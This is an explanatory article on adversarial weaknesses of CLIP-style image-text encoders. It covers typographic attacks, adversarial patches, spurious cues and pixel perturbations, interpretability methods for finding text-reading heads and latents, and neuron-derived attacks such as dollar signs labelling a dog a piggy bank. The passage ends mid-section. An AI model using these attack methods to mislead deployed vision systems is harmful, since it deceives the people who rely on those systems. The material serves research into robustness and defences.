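# Can interpretable features predict and repair adversarial weaknesses in image-text models?

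## How image-text encoders work and how they are fooled

An image-text encoder is a neural network that turns images and text into vectors (lists of numbers) in one shared space, where a photograph lies close to a sentence that describes it. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021. Engineers use CLIP and its successors to label and search images, filter web data, guide image generators and give language models image input. These encoders also make mistakes that no person would. If someone attaches a sheet of paper with "iPad" written on it to an apple, CLIP's answer shifts from "apple" towards "iPad".

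Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have found parts of CLIP that they can describe in ordinary words. Some parts respond mostly to writing, others to water in the background or to blond hair. If a description is correct, an engineer should be able to use it to work out which pictures will fool the model and which part to switch off to prevent those errors. Testing this idea requires some knowledge of how the encoder arrives at its answer and some agreement on what counts as success.

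### Contrastive training and zero-shot classification

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet with their captions. The captions serve as labels, so nobody has to label the images by hand. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image vector with every caption vector. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A batch of N pairs gives an N × N grid of similarities, in which N entries belong to real pairs and the other N² − N to mismatches. Training is called "contrastive" because it raises the similarity of real pairs and lowers that of mismatches.

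The trained model can then sort pictures into classes it was not trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a cat", encodes the resulting sentences, and picks the class whose encoded sentence is closest to the encoded image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy. This matched ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures.

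To turn similarities into probabilities, CLIP uses the softmax function. With s for the similarity of the image to each class sentence and τ for a "temperature" that the model learns in training, the probability of class i is

p(i) = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

During training, Radford and colleagues stopped 1/τ from rising above 100. At that ceiling, a gap of a few hundredths between two similarities is enough to settle the answer. Take a photograph of a cat and two candidate labels, with invented numbers:

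| | "a photo of a cat" | "a photo of a goose" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain photograph: similarity | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Plain photograph: probability | 95% | 5% |
| "Goose" written on it: similarity | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| "Goose" written on it: probability | 2% | 98% |

In the plain photograph, the cat's similarity is 0.03 higher than the goose's. Multiplied by 100 that is 3, and e³ is about 20, so the odds are 20 to 1 for the cat. Adding the written word lowers the cat's similarity by only 0.02 and raises the goose's by 0.05. The goose now leads by 0.04, and e⁴ is about 55, so the odds are about 55 to 1 for the goose, even though the image vector is nearly as similar to the cat label as before. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the cat and goose pairing and shows CLIP making this mistake. The example also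 depends on "goose" being one of the candidate labels. A written word that matches no candidate may change the image vector, but CLIP cannot choose it as the label.

Image-text models probably learn to read from their training captions, which often repeat words shown in the images. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software over LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion image-caption pairs. They found text in 55% of the images. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the image with identical spelling, or 30% when allowing for recognition errors. For such pairs, which might show book covers, posters or products, a model can easily match the image to its caption by reading the text. When Lin and colleagues painted over the text, the average similarity between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. It fell only to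 0.326 when they instead painted over areas where other images had text. They also trained new CLIP models on selected parts of the data. Models trained mostly on captions that repeated the image's text learned to read well but lost most of their ability to classify objects.

LAION's builders used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs with a similarity below 0.28, which favoured images containing text that matched their captions. The open replications of CLIP, known as OpenCLIP, were then trained on the remaining pairs, so the original model helped select the data for its own replications. Lin and colleagues found a stronger bias toward written text in OpenCLIP than in the original.

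As a result, CLIP's image encoder places a picture of a written word near pictures of the thing it names. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) used only the image encoder to match ImageNet photographs to plain images of the printed class names. The match was correct 10.6% of the time among 1,000 names, about a hundred times better than guessing.

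### Inside the image encoder

Most research on CLIP's internals concerns versions whose image encoder is a vision transformer. This network cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. In a name such as ViT-B/16, the letter gives the size of the network (B for base, then L, H, g and bigG) and the number gives the width of a patch in pixels. At the usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, ViT-B/16 uses 196 patches. The network adds one more token, the class token, which starts with no image content. The class token gathers information as it passes through the layers, and a final linear map turns it into the image vector.

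Every layer has an attention step and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) step. The attention step runs several heads in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over all the tokens, adding up to one, and copies a blend of their contents to that token in those proportions. Heads therefore move information between tokens, and a written word in the corner of a photograph can affect the answer only if heads carry information about it to the class token, directly or through other tokens. ViT-B has 144 heads across all its layers, and ViT-bigG has 576. The MLP step processes each token separately. Each of its thousands of neurons detects one pattern of numbers in the token and adds a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the pattern is present.

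All these contributions go into a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. If l is the state of the tokens after a layer, then

new l = old l + attention output + MLP output

and the final class token is its starting value plus everything that heads and MLPs added along the way. This bookkeeping is what makes the encoder open to dissection. One can single out what one head contributed, remove it, and recompute the similarity to "goose". The sum is less simple than it looks, though, because later layers compute their contributions from the state that earlier layers left behind. Take out a head in the middle of the network, and much of what follows changes as well.

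### Neurons, heads and latents as features

A feature here means any internal unit with a trigger we can describe. Neurons are the smallest candidates. In 2021 OpenAI described a "Spider-Man" neuron in a convolutional version of CLIP (not a vision transformer) that responds to a picture of a spider, the printed word "spider" and the comic-book hero. Those triggers share a theme, but many other neurons respond most strongly to pictures with no subject in common. For such a neuron, a label like "responds to dogs" would be true but badly incomplete.

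The usual explanation is that a model can use far more concepts than it has neurons, so training assigns concepts to directions that span many neurons, and these directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the concepts appear in the same picture, but each neuron ends up involved in several unrelated concepts. A model may therefore represent something without having a dedicated neuron for it. OpenAI noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but looked for a "San Francisco" neuron and did not find one.

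Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to recover those directions. An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites an activation x, for instance one token at one layer, as

x ≈ f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + … + b

Here each n is a direction from a large learned dictionary, each f measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises the distance between x and its reconstruction. It also penalises the total size of the f's, which makes most of them zero. Some versions replace this second penalty by keeping only the k largest f's. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and people name latents by looking at the images that activate them most. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on every layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32. They found latents for blondness, for land and water backgrounds and for writing,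 whereas the model's own neurons responded to mixtures of concepts.

However, those SAEs were less sparse than comparable ones for the language model GPT-2, with several times as many latents active (between 300 and 700 on a typical patch). Their reconstructions are also incomplete, and the latents don't identify what is missing.

Attention heads are larger units than neurons or latents, and one head can carry several kinds of information. But they are already part of the model, with a known location and a visible attention pattern, so finding them doesn't require training a second network.

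A description drawn from example images is only a hypothesis about what a unit does. As Liu and colleagues point out, a head can direct a lot of attention to a patch with writing in it and still pass on something other than the word. The standard way to test a description is ablation, which means replacing the unit's output with zero, or with its average over many images, and checking how the answer changes. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) ablates a head by setting to zero what it adds to the class token, leaving the other tokens unchanged. To ablate a latent, one subtracts its term fn from the activation. Ablation is a blunt test because it removes everything the unit carries, including what the description leaves out.

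### Four ways to fool the encoder

The word "goose" on the cat photograph is a typographic attack, which exploits a weakness that OpenAI's researchers found while cataloguing neurons. The attacker needs a pen, some paper and a reasonable guess at the labels the system chooses from, but no access to the model. The attack works on physical objects in front of a camera as well as on image files.

An adversarial patch is a visible region of the picture that pushes the model towards a wrong answer. In the classic form, a program starts from random colours and repeatedly adjusts the patch to raise the score of the wrong class across many pictures and positions, so that one printed patch works in many scenes. To optimise a patch this way, the attacker needs the model's weights, a similar model to practise on, or a great many queries. A cruder patch is a cut-out picture of something else pasted into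 the scene, which takes no more skill than writing a note.

Spurious correlations can fool a model even when nobody has tampered with the image. If most waterbirds in the training data appear in front of water, a model can score well by relying on the water, and it will then misclassify a duck in a forest. An adversary who knows the cue can choose or stage such pictures, but they also occur naturally.

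Small pixel perturbations are the best-known attack on image models, and unlike the attacks above, they add nothing to the picture that a person could name. The attacker uses the model's gradients to change nearly every pixel by an amount too slight to see, such as 4 steps on a brightness scale of 255. This usually requires the model's weights or a close substitute, and control over the exact digital file. Knowing that an attention head responds to text suggests writing a word on the image, but it doesn't suggest how to change individual pixels. Interpretable features should therefore have their best chance with the visible attacks.

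### What counts as a prediction and as a repair

A feature predicts a weakness if it leads someone to name an attack, or the part of the model responsible for one, before running the test. The prediction has to come first because an encoder has hundreds of heads and an SAE may have tens of thousands of latents, so a search after a failure will always find some unit that was active at the time. A fair test uses images that played no role in choosing the unit and compares it with others, such as the same number of heads picked at random. Since 2021, people have been able to guess that a written word might mislead CLIP without studying its heads, so a description of a head has to add something to that guess, such as which words, which models or which images.

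A repair must meet three conditions. Attacked accuracy, the share of attacked pictures that the model labels with the true object, must rise. Clean accuracy, the same share on unaltered pictures, must not fall, though Hufe and colleagues allow a loss of one percentage point on their reference set. And new attacks must not undo the gain. The same conditions apply to adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacks generated against it during training.

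Clean accuracy on photographs of objects is a lenient measure for a defence that stops the model from reading, since a model could lose the ability to read a street sign without scoring any lower. Liu and colleagues add a useful check by counting how often the model still picks the written word. If that number falls while object accuracy stays low, something other than the word is causing the errors.

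Researchers test the condition about new attacks least. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that it is good practice to test a defence against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. They hold that such attacks are not feasible here because writing on an image is not a smooth operation that an attacker could optimise with gradients. That conclusion seems premature, because an attacker can try a few hundred combinations of word, font, size and position and keep whatever works, without using gradients.

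### The test sets

Studies in this area reuse the same few image datasets. The accuracies in the table are for models without any defence. For the four typographic datasets, Liu and colleagues averaged accuracy over five OpenCLIP models. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the figures are worst-group accuracies for a conventionally trained ResNet-50.

| Test set | Contents | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
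| RTA-100 | Objects with a misleading written label | 1,000 images, 100 categories | 55.1% |
| Disentangling | Everyday objects with sticky notes | 180 images, 20 objects (or 171 and 19) | 45.6% |
| PAINT | Everyday objects with sticky notes | 110 images | 55.1% |
| ImageNet-100 with added text | Photographs with a wrong class name added by computer | 5,000 images in one version | 57.7% |
| Waterbirds | Birds pasted onto land or water | 4,795 training images, smallest group 56 | 60.0% |
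| CelebA | Celebrity faces | 162,770 training images, smallest group 1,387 | 41.1% |

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) introduced RTA-100 because the existing sets were so small. On these real-world sets, Azuma and Matsui let the model choose among all the object names and all the written words. The PAINT set is named after a retraining method from *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022). For the Disentangling set, Materzyńska and colleagues report 180 images of 20 objects in their text but 200 images in a figure caption, while Azuma and Matsui count 171 images in 19 categories. Both 180 and 171 work out to nine images per object, so the later count probably leaves out one object.

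At an accuracy near 55%, sampling error alone gives a margin of about nine points either way with 110 images, and about three with 1,000. A two-point lead on PAINT is therefore almost no evidence that one method is better than another.

"ImageNet-100 with added text" refers to several datasets, each built on 100 of ImageNet's classes. Hufe and colleagues print a wrong class name at a random spot in an ordinary typeface, which lowers the accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-L from 79.8% to 51.9%. Liu and colleagues use an image-editing model to work the word into the scene in one of seven styles, including neon signs, billboards and engraved plates. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) uses the same editing model and also has seven styles, and half of its edits change less than 11.5% of the picture. Scores on one version are not comparable with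 scores on another. Liu and colleagues also take their clean pictures from one published version of ImageNet-100 and their pictures with text from another, so the added text may not account for all of the fall in accuracy from 81.5% to 57.7%.

Waterbirds and CelebA need a different measure because average accuracy hides the failure. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photo collection and placing them on backgrounds from another, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Bird type and background define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among them. Their ResNet-50 classified 97.3% of the test pictures correctly on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair and the misleading cue was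 gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Joseph and colleagues instead classify gender, with hair colour as the misleading cue, so their CelebA results are not directly comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues.

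## Locating the parts of an encoder that read text

Only a small share of an encoder's attention heads and SAE latents carry information about writing. Researchers have used five methods to find them, which differ in how small a part they can isolate and in the data they need.

| Method | What it locates | Images | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes (Hufe and colleagues) | Layers | ImageNet-100 with printed class names | Object and printed word |
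| Typographic Attention Score (Hufe and colleagues) | Heads | 10,000 photographs with text in a fixed place | None |
| Difference in latent activation (Joseph and colleagues) | Latents in the last layer | ImageNet to train the SAE, ImageNet-100 with and without text to choose latents | Object labels to tune two thresholds |
| Random directions (*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*) | Heads in the last fifth of the layers | 1,280 images with text in known places | None at the default threshold |
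| Transcoder with one encoder per head (Liu and colleagues) | Heads and latents in the last fifth of the layers | ImageNet to train the transcoder, 50,000 images to score it | None for one score, a small tuning set for the other |

### Linear probes on the class token

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations to find out what information they contain. Hufe and colleagues ran their ImageNet-100 pictures with added text through five OpenCLIP models and recorded the class token after every layer. If h is the class token at some layer, the probe gives each class the score

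score = w · h + b

and picks the class with the highest score. The weights w and the constant b come from training, and every layer gets its own probe. The researchers trained one set of probes to name the object and another to name the printed word.

At the last layer, the word probes were more than 99% correct in all five models, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 words. Their accuracy was low in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. The object probes improved gradually from layer to layer, as one would expect if many layers each contribute a little. The sudden rise for words suggests that a few components copy the word to the class token within a few layers, which would make them easier to switch off.

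Those components are probably attention heads, since only they can carry a word from its patch to the class token. Consistent with this, probe accuracy rose after attention steps and tended to fall after MLP steps. Hufe and colleagues also counted how many principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) were needed to cover 95% of the variation in the class token. In ViT-B this number rose after attention and fell after the MLPs, most clearly in layers 3 to 7. But near the end, the MLPs of layers 9 and 11 increased the number, and the attention step of layer 11 sharply reduced it.

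The researchers conclude that MLPs compress or discard information. Some of the apparent loss may be a change of format, since a linear probe misses information that an MLP has re-encoded in a more complicated way. Either way, almost all of the information about the written word is readable again at the last layer.

Probes narrow the search only to a range of layers, each with a dozen or more heads, and they show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. They can also learn the wrong thing. Hufe and colleagues trained another linear classifier to separate pictures with computer-printed labels from the originals, and it did so perfectly. But it classified many original photographs containing real writing as free of text, apparently because it had learned what the printed labels looked like.

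### Attention to text patches

To get from layers to heads, Hufe and colleagues measured where each head directs the attention of the class token. Their Typographic Attention Score is the share of a head's attention to the image that falls on patches with text:

T = average over images of (attention on text patches ÷ attention on all patches)

The published formula sums over the images instead of averaging over them, which doesn't change the ranking of the heads. Computing the score requires knowing which patches contain text, so the researchers took 10,000 photographs with almost no writing in them, printed text at the bottom centre of each, and counted the two lowest rows of patches as text.

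Two rows of ViT-B/16's 14 × 14 grid contain 28 of its 196 patches, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over the picture scores about 14%. A head that scores 57% gives the text four times that share. Hufe and colleagues marked heads as unusual if they scored at least two standard deviations above the model's average. In ViT-B, all such heads are in the second half of the network, and word-probe accuracy starts to climb steeply only after the layers that contain them. The four larger models show a similar match between high-scoring heads and rising probe accuracy.

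The top scorer in ViT-B is head 5 of layer 6. On pictures without text, its attention tends to go to the class token, which acts as an "attention sink" that takes up attention when the patches contain nothing relevant to the head. On pictures with text, more of its attention goes to the patches. The amount of attention on the patches is enough to separate the two kinds of picture fairly well. In random pairs of one picture with printed text and one without, the picture with text has the higher value 89% of the time. The original photographs also fall into two groups, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags in the group with high values. Since nobody had added that text for the experiment, this is better evidence that the head responds to writing than its score on the prepared images.

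The score ignores attention to the class token. A head that gives 90% of its attention to the class token, 6% to text and 4% to the rest of the picture therefore scores 60%, the same as a head that gives 60% to text and 40% to the rest, even though the second head attends to text ten times as much. Because the text position is fixed, a head that always attends to the lower edge of a picture would also score well, even with no text there. Scoring the same photographs before and after adding the text would expose such heads.

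### Why attention to text is not enough

A more basic problem is that a head can attend to writing and pass on something else. As Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out, the output of a head is a weighted sum

y = α₁f(x₁) + α₂f(x₂) + … + αₙf(xₙ)

where α is the attention to a token and f(x) is the vector that the head computes from that token. If f(x) is close to zero, the head passes on almost nothing from the token, however large α is.

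In the language model BERT, many heads give very large weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage and carries little content. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of αf(x) instead of the weight α alone and found that the separator contributes little, because its f(x) tends to be short where its α is large (the rank correlation is −0.69). A small weight can also contribute a lot if the vector is long. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds 2.0 to the sum, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

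A long vector from a text patch may not encode the word. It could instead encode the colour of the sign, the sharp edges of the letters or the wall behind them. For a typographic attack, it matters whether the head passes on the word "goose" or only the presence of high contrast in the lower left of the image. To tell which, one has to examine the content of the vectors.

### Latents that respond to added text

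Joseph and colleagues examined content directly, using the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They compared ImageNet-100 pictures with copies to which they had added text, and selected every latent whose activation f satisfied

average f with text > average f without text + τ

The dictionary has 49,152 latents, 64 for each of the 768 dimensions of an activation in CLIP's ViT-B/32. The researchers tested a range of values for the threshold τ on validation images and chose 1.

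A rule based on averages favours latents that respond to any writing over latents that respond to a particular word. Suppose a latent's activation is 10 whenever "goose" appears and 0 otherwise. If the added text is "goose" in one picture out of a hundred, it raises the latent's average by only 0.1, and the rule misses the latent. To catch more relevant latents, Joseph and colleagues added every latent whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a latent already selected. The final set contains 495 latents, about 1% of the dictionary.

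A cosine of 0.2 is very unlikely to be chance, even though it corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, because the cosine of two random directions in 768 dimensions is typically within about 0.04 of zero. The added latents may still represent things that often appear with writing, such as packaging or road signs, rather than the writing itself.

Joseph and colleagues applied this method only to the residual stream at the last layer, so their latents show that information about text is present there, but not which heads put it there. Stopping the word from reaching the class token requires a method that combines the content of the vectors with the attention of each head.

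### Random directions inside a head

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) combines the two with a short piece of calculus. Take one head and the attention it pays on behalf of the class token. Let Aⱼ be the attention weight on token j and sⱼ the raw score from which the softmax computes that weight. Now choose a direction u in the space of the head's output, which might stand for "writing". Let Vⱼ be the amount of u in the vector that token j supplies. The amount of u in the head's output is then

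F = Σⱼ AⱼVⱼ

To find out which tokens are responsible for F, one asks how F would change with a slightly higher raw score for token j. Attention weights must add up to one, so a higher sⱼ raises Aⱼ at the rate Aⱼ(1 − Aⱼ) and lowers every other weight Aₖ at the rate AⱼAₖ. Therefore

∂F/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ(1 − Aⱼ)Vⱼ − Σₖ≠ⱼ AⱼAₖVₖ = Aⱼ(Vⱼ − F)

A token gets a high attribution if the head attends to it and it supplies more of u than the head's weighted average. Here is an invented head that gives most of its attention to a text patch, with u standing for writing in one case and fur in the other.

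| Token | Attention A | V for writing | Attribution | V for fur | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with text | 0.6 | 2 | +0.48 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Patch with cat | 0.3 | 0 | −0.36 | 2 | +0.42 |
| Class token | 0.1 | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | −0.06 |

F is 1.2 for writing and 0.6 for fur. The Typographic Attention Score is 0.6/0.9, or 67%, for both because it does not depend on V. The text patch's attribution is positive for writing and negative for fur.

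The normalised Text Attribution Score (nTAS) condenses these attributions into one number. It sets negative attributions to zero, averages the rest over the text patches to get M(text) and over the other patches to get M(other), and computes

nTAS = M(text) / (M(text) + M(other))

In the example, the score is 1 for writing and 0 for fur. Because both averages are per patch, a head with no preference scores about 0.5 no matter how much of the picture the text covers.

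The calculation needs a direction u, and nobody knows in advance which direction stands for writing. The paper's answer is to draw many at random, 16 for each dimension of the head's output. That makes 1,024 for a head in ViT-B, which has 64 dimensions. To see why this could work, split the vector of a text patch into αc + ξ, where c is the true direction for writing, α is its strength, and ξ is everything else the patch supplies. A random u picks up a signal α(c · u) and interference ξ · u. It gives a clean picture if the signal from the weakest text patch exceeds the largest interference from any of the N tokens. If r is the length of the largest ξ divided by α, and one asks for no extra safety margin, the paper's approximation for the chance of success reduces to

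p ≈ N^(−2r²)

With N = 197 tokens and interference as strong as the signal (r = 1), p is about 1 in 39,000, and a 95% chance of at least one success requires about 116,000 draws. With interference half as strong, p is about 7%, and 41 draws give the same chance. The approximation overstates p in both cases, but p depends just as steeply on r under the exact normal distribution.

Working inside a single head therefore helps. The full residual stream of ViT-B has 768 dimensions and contains the contributions of every head so far, all of which count as interference. A head's own 64 dimensions contain only what that head carries, so the interference vector ξ is shorter. The smaller number of dimensions itself matters less, because signal and interference shrink together as dimensions are added.

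However, this argument may not explain why the method can rank heads. The final score of a head is an average over all the random directions, including the vast majority that match nothing. For a random u, the average positive attribution of token j is proportional to

Aⱼ × the distance between token j's vector and the head's output

The score can be large even if no direction represents the concept of writing. It approximately resembles the measure of Kobayashi and colleagues, with a correction for what the head would output anyway. The match is not exact because the published score averages ratios. A high score shows that the text patches supply a lot of distinctive content, but not that this content is the word. Individual directions can be more informative. The paper shows one with an nTAS of 0.90 whose attributions fall almost entirely on lettering.

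The method is a sensible starting point for someone who only wants a list of heads, because it takes very little compute. Finding the heads on one graphics processor took between 7.5 seconds for ViT-B/16 and 45.7 seconds for ViT-bigG. The method uses 1,280 ImageNet pictures with random words printed along a margin, and requires the location of the text but no labels for what the pictures show. The scores vary little between random draws once there are about eight directions per dimension.

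The number of selected heads depends on a threshold. By default, the method selects heads that score more than one standard deviation above the average for their layer. In ViT-H/14, this gives 15 heads, while a threshold of half a standard deviation gives 24 and a threshold of two gives 4. Because the threshold is relative to each layer, it will usually select at least one head even in layers where no head reads much text. In ViT-H/14, for example, the paper reports low scores throughout layers 22 to 26.

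The search also covers only the last fifth of the layers, roughly the last two of twelve in ViT-B, so it excludes layer 6, which contains the head with the highest Typographic Attention Score. The two methods may have found different stages of the same process, with some heads bringing the word to the class token and later ones strengthening it. Because the search leaves out earlier layers, its list of heads may be incomplete.

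### A dictionary with a separate encoder for each head

In a later paper, Liu and colleagues, the same six researchers, replaced the random directions with learned ones. They trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a later activation instead of reproducing its input. Theirs takes the outputs x₁, x₂, … of all the heads in a layer and predicts what the attention step as a whole adds to the residual stream. Each head has its own encoder W, and all heads share one decoder D:

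latents z = the 128 largest entries of (W₁x₁, W₂x₂, …) + constants

prediction = Dz + constants

A head with 64 dimensions gets 1,024 latents. Training took 30 rounds, each on a random tenth of ImageNet's training pictures, without labels.

Giving each head its own encoder ensures that every latent belongs to one head. The researchers also trained transcoders of the same size with a single encoder for all heads. In those, the typical latent drew only 10 to 14% of its strength from its most important head, not much more than the 6 to 8% that an even mixture would give, so assigning it to a head would be close to arbitrary. However, separate encoders predict somewhat less accurately. In ViT-B/16, they left 9 to 12% of the variation unexplained, while the single encoder left 7 to 9%.

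The formula Aⱼ(Vⱼ − F) gives an attribution map for a latent when u is that latent's encoder direction. Averaging nTAS over a head's latents gives a score for the head. Liu and colleagues prepare the pictures by shrinking each one to 80% of its height or width and printing a word in the freed strip, so the text never covers the object. Two latents in layer 10 of ViT-B/16 have an nTAS of 0.92. The natural pictures that activate them most show product labels, book covers, watermarks and engraved plaques, and the attribution falls on the letters.

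The maps also show cases where attention is misleading. In a test picture of a boar with a neon sign saying "cauliflower", two of the selected heads in ViT-B/16 spread their attention over distracting parts of the scene, while their attributions stayed on the text. One of them, head 7 of layer 10, picked up "cauliflower" but missed the word "pot" on a melon in another picture. Head 11 of layer 11 covered "pot" well but "cauliflower" only in part. Different heads seem to pick up different words, so a search based on a handful of words could easily miss some heads.

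The Text Attribution Score finds heads that respond to the look of script, rather than heads that read in the full sense. When Liu and colleagues replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of the heads hardly changed in ViT-B/16 (a rank correlation of 0.98) and stayed similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79). In ViT-B/16, a blank or solid-coloured strip gave about as useful a ranking as printed words, which suggests that some of its supposed text heads respond to borders of any kind. In ViT-H/14, strips without script gave a much poorer ranking.

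### Finding text heads by the clarity of their latents

All the methods so far require someone to add text to pictures. Liu and colleagues also use a score that does without this, which they adapted from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025). Take the N pictures that activate a latent most and let eᵢ be the CLIP vector of picture i. The Clarity Score is the average similarity over all pairs of different pictures:

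clarity = average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all i ≠ j

A latent for Siamese cats has high clarity because its top pictures all show Siamese cats, and CLIP places them close together. The top pictures for a writing latent might show a camera lens, a shop front and a paperback, which have only lettering in common. CLIP's vectors mainly reflect the objects, so the pictures' average similarity is low, and so is the latent's clarity. The two text latents from layer 10 of ViT-B/16 score 0.23 and 0.27 for clarity, while two object latents from the same layer score 0.70 and 0.72. Liu and colleagues count a head as text-reading if the average clarity of its latents is at least one standard deviation below the average for its layer.

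The clarity score doesn't refer to text, but it broadly agrees with nTAS. In all 29 late layers examined across five models, heads with lower clarity tended to have a higher nTAS. The correlation in any single layer is uncertain because each layer has so few heads. The ranking by clarity is also stable. Rankings from different random sets of just 1,000 pictures had a correlation of at least 0.90, and retraining the transcoders for ViT-B/16 twice with new random seeds did not change which heads were selected.

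The choice of pictures matters more than their number. CLIP places pictures with the same word near each other, so if a word recurs often, a text latent's top pictures can cluster tightly and give it a misleadingly high clarity. Liu and colleagues tested this by printing words from a list of 100 on 2,500 pictures. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, 69% of the text latents had the same word on at least half of their ten top pictures. With a list of only five words, the ranking of heads lost most of its value in ViT-B/16 and all of it in ViT-H/14. The remedy was to compare the same top pictures using vectors from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, because its training doesn't encourage it to group pictures by the words in them. DINOv2 is probably also the better choice for scoring product photographs, where brand names repeat.

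Low clarity can also have causes unrelated to text. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* treats it as a sign that a unit mixes several concepts. To measure mixing, the method splits a unit's example pictures into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each, and subtracts the similarity of the two sums from 1. A latent that responds to both teapots and tractors would score high on mixing and low on clarity, even with no writing in the pictures. Separate encoders stop a latent from mixing the outputs of different heads but not from mixing concepts within one head, so Liu and colleagues go too far in arguing that they guarantee latents with a single meaning. A latent for a colour or a texture could also have low clarity. Before switching off a head because of this score, it is worth checking whether the top pictures of its latents contain writing.

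## Turning a feature description into a predicted attack

Knowing which heads carry written words shows where a typographic attack takes effect, but an attacker also needs to know what to write. The usual reasoning is that if a unit responds to X and pushes the image vector towards class Y, then adding X to a picture of something else should make the model classify it as Y. This prediction can fail if X activates the unit only weakly in a crowded picture, if other units outweigh it, or if the description of the unit is incomplete.

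### The finance neuron and other typographic attacks

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) catalogued neurons in the last convolutional layer of the CLIP model RN50x4. For each neuron, they looked at the photographs that activated it most, synthetic pictures optimised to activate it, and the English words that activated it most when shown as printed text. Many descriptions therefore included text that could be used in an attack. One neuron responds to waste containers and to the printed words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". Another, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The model classified a photograph of a dog as a "piggy bank" when those dollar signs were written over it.

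To measure how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues printed each text at the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A linear classifier on top of CLIP's features then assigned each photograph to one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Without added text, it classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. An attack succeeded if the classifier chose the intended wrong class with the text but not without it.

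| Text | Intended wrong class | Source of the text | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | Neuron | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | Search of class names | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | Neuron | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | Neuron | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Only the attacks on "waste container", "Siamese cat" and "piggy bank" came from looking at neurons. The researchers found "iPod", "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "shark" and "library" by searching the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked as attacks, although neurons help explain the well-known "iPod" label. The general idea did not require a catalogue of neurons either. According to the article's list of contributions, Alec Radford proposed typographic attacks when the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images.

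So the neurons added a few words that are not class names. "Trash" is nearly a synonym of "waste container", and anyone who knew that CLIP can read might have tried it. The dollar signs were a less obvious choice and also the least successful. The layer has about 2,560 neurons, and Goh and colleagues do not report how many other words they tried. The waste-container neuron also responds to necklaces, which suggests an attack that is not on their list.

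A correct description of a neuron can still give a wrong prediction of the answer. Rohin Shah, who summarised the article for the *Alignment Newsletter*, cautioned against concluding that CLIP takes the apple for an iPod. The model may well represent an apple with a paper label, but it has to choose a single class name. Shah later reported that better prompts make these attacks much less effective. (Prompts would not have changed the success rates in the table, because the linear classifier does not use them.)

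Shah also summarised a test by Stanislav Fort, who added a handwritten sticker with the correct class name to every test picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Anyone who knew that CLIP responds to text in images could have predicted the rise. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) count SigLIP, a later image-text encoder, among the models vulnerable to typographic attacks.

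### Pasting one photograph into another

Researchers had already derived attacks from features in ordinary image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes. In 2019, Shan Carter and colleagues presented an "activation atlas", which uses synthetic pictures to show what a network responds to. They used it to design copy-and-paste attacks, which add a natural picture to an image as a patch.

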